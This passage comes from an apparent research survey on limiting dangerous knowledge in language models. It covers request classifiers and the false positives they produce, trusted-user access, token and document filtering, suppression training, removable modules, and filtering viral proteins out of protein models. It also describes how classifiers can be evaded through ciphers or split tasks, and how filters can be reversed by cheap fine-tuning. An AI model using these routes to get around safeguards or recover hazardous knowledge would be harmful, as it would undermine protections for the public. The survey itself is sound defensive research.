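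Their other argument is that, even without a cipher, someone can split a forbidden task into harmless questions, ask them separately, and put the answers together without the model. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time does not flag the task, because no single exchange contains anything forbidden.

These arguments rule out a perfect check, but they don't establish how often a real one will fail. A company can refuse any text its classifier can't read, and few customers would object to losing ciphers. Splitting a task works only for a user who knows which pieces to ask for, and a beginner usually doesn't.

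Filtering requests mainly burdens honest users. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In ten million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Many of the people blocked would be doctors and biologists, because their questions look most like the dangerous ones. A higher threshold would block fewer of them but miss more dangerous requests.

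### Access for trusted users

A company can decide which people may use sensitive material instead of judging every request. In O'Brien and colleagues' approach, everyone uses the same filtered model, but only trusted users can access a database of dual-use papers. This makes premise 3 false for other users, provided they can't get the papers elsewhere. If a paper is on the open web, an untrusted user can paste it in, leaving the check on inputs as the only safeguard.

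O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find a passage gains little from the model. This is true when the person needs facts, but not when they need help with a procedure that has gone wrong.

Rathi and Radford propose two versions of the model, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They think a developer could make the fully capable version fairly cheaply by teaching the filtered one the missing subject. Having the subject in the weights may matter for work that needs the background at every step. The database is simpler to run, because the company has only one model and can close the database at any time.

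Both proposals depend on the company choosing the right people, and on those people guarding their accounts.

### Making a subject costly to learn

When the weights are public, the developer cannot control who uses the model or what they give it. The remaining option is to make the missing subject harder for the model to learn.

Rathi and Radford tried to keep a model from learning one subject by filtering its training data token by token. An article on hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about salmonella, and a filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard the entire article. Small passages can matter, since GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. The training program then ignored the model's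 predictions of those tokens and, in the stricter version, also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

Token filtering and document filtering both worked better as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the model trained with strict token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and it once described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. It lost a little ability in biology but did as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects.

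In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to document filtering. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of that material as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make those examples less likely. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

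| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20 |

Suppression became much more effective as models grew larger, but document filtering alone did not. Suppression had a fairly small effect on other subjects. At the largest size, the suppressed model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but it did somewhat worse than the filtered model on biology questions.

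The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since two million tokens is a few hundred scientific papers, or 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining data. Every method eventually failed. Glarou and Jaggi used only one pretraining run for each model, and their largest model is tiny by current standards.

Token filtering did much better in Rathi and Radford's headline result than in this table because the seven-thousandfold gap measures how little medicine a model learned from the filtered text, while the table measures how fast it learns once it is given medical text. In the table, the largest token-filtered model needed only about twice as much text as the document-filtered one. Rathi and Radford's own fine-tuning tests favoured token filtering more strongly, by a factor of roughly nine at 1.8 billion weights. Chollet's distinction implies that a model that knows very little may still learn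 quickly.

Both studies measure learning by retraining. Neither measures what the model can do with a medical page in its prompt, so a factor of 20 in the table does not necessarily mean that a prompt is any less effective. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn from a few examples that a search tool puts in its context.

### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

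Serving different users different models is expensive if each one needs its own pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a way to get two versions from one training run. They reserve a small part of each layer, roughly 2% to 3%, for the sensitive subject. The training program then treats three kinds of text differently:

1. When a classifier has labelled a text as sensitive, the whole model predicts it, but training changes only the reserved weights.
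2. When a text is known to be harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. When the label is uncertain, the model trains normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to make the restricted version and leaves them alone in the full version.

This method is preferable to filtering because of how it handles uncertain texts. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, sensitive text that the classifier missed mostly changes those weights too, so the developer removes what the model learned from it along with the rest. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an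 ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of Spanish.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. The restricted model was as hard to retrain in biology as a model whose training text had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The restricted model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

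The full version, however, was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing, because so little of the network could learn from biology texts. When the researchers loosened the separation, that figure rose to 70%, but the restricted version also kept more biology (12%, compared with 5% after filtering out the biology articles). A developer therefore has to choose between a better model for trusted users and a model for everyone else that contains less biology knowledge.

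*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. The model has a main network and four small add-on modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module learns mainly from its own subject. The company can switch on any combination of modules, which gives 16 versions from a single training run, although the researchers did not test them all. To make five versions by filtering, they had to pretrain five models.

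With 800 million weights, the modular model nearly matched separately filtered models in what it kept and what it lost. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion weights and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. The modular models followed the same trend. A simpler method, which adds small sets of trained weights to a filtered model afterwards, did about as well with one subject switched on but worse with several.

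The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When half the training text had no label, the modular model without its modules had learned about as much of the removed subjects as an ordinary model would with 60% of the training. The filtered models had learned about as much as an ordinary model would with 85%. Even 60% is a lot for subjects the developer meant to remove, though part of it is probably general language skill, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

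Roland and colleagues warn that if a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

These methods make it easier to grant access according to trust, but they don't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their restricted model to be as vulnerable to this as a model trained on filtered data.

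Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue against removing hazardous knowledge. They put a marker before hazardous sentences during further training, then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The developer never adds the marker in public use. On a model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79% to 18%, while average accuracy on general and ordinary biology questions fell only from 80% to 74%. Ordinary refusal training cut accuracy on hazardous questions to 2%, but it also cut the other average to 48%. The model refused more precisely when it had learned more of the hazardous material.

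Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. After refusal training, their strictly filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary questions more often. But a model that has hardly seen any medicine can easily tell it from everything else. The same filtering left models worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Lee and colleagues needed a finer distinction, between hazardous and ordinary virology, and knowledge seems to help there. But their method assumes that the company controls the model, and someone with the weights would have the hazardous knowledge too.

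### Models that read only proteins

A narrow model avoids some of these difficulties, since its users may have no way to give it a textbook. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of such models called ESM-2. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings, much as a language model predicts words.

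Some developers of biological models leave out viral data because a model trained on it could help someone design a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Their strictest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out 4.8% of the data.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins at every model size, and the effect grew with size. Their performance on other proteins hardly changed. The models were also scored on how well their predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect. On viral proteins, this score rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 with a slightly looser filter. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models had performed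 best.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins almost entirely restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Getting the removed data is not an obstacle here, because most viral sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost about $50 in computing for someone who already has suitable text.

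The models could also improve on viral proteins without seeing any more of them. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins took it 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score on viral mutations. The unfiltered model gained more from the same training, so it kept its advantage.

Maiwald and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether ESM-2 can learn from its context. In normal use the model receives a single protein sequence, so nobody can explain virology to it in words. Some other protein models retrieve related sequences while they work. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that filtering may be less effective for those models, because they could learn about a virus from the retrieved sequences.

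Narrowness therefore stops users from getting around a filter through the prompt, but not through fine-tuning. The filter might last if a company kept a model like ESM-2 on its own computers, as in Drexler's proposal. But developers usually publish the weights of biological models, and these models are small enough for many people to retrain. A narrow model can also be dangerous within its own subject, and ESM-2's subject is the biology that the filter was meant to cover.

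### Reducing the ability to learn

Developers could also try to make a large model a worse learner in general, and could probably do so by training it hard on a narrow range of work. In earlier experiments, Raventós and colleagues' small transformer failed on new problems when its training included too few different ones, and ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of languages made Šnajdr and colleagues' model worse at using a dictionary for other languages.

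For some products, such as the program that labels photographs of cells, this would do no harm. But neither the insurance company with the claims handbook nor a firm that writes instruction packages for its agents would have much reason to buy such a model.

Shortening the context is a milder version of the same idea, but it would mostly hurt legitimate users. Short prompts worked well for both the filtered biology models and Kalamang. A context limit would block the insurer's handbook long before it blocked a single well-chosen page.

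The ability to learn also seems hard to confine to a removable module. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues could separate virology or Spanish because a classifier can label texts by subject. Nearly every text gives a model some practice at using what came earlier on the page, so no particular set of texts stands out to label.

The remaining option is to make a model worse at learning one subject. Circuit breaking did this for biology in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but it also shut out legitimate readers and was easy to undo. DETER may be more durable because it slows the learning of medicine by fine-tuning, and it does limited harm elsewhere. It might also make the model worse at reading medicine. Penalising a model for producing certain facts had that side effect in Peng and colleagues' unlearning experiments, and Glarou and Jaggi's reverse steps are a similar penalty.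 If the same thing happens, the suppressed model would make less use of a pasted manual than a filtered model does, which would also make it less useful to a medical student. Researchers could test this by giving both models the same medical page and asking questions about it.
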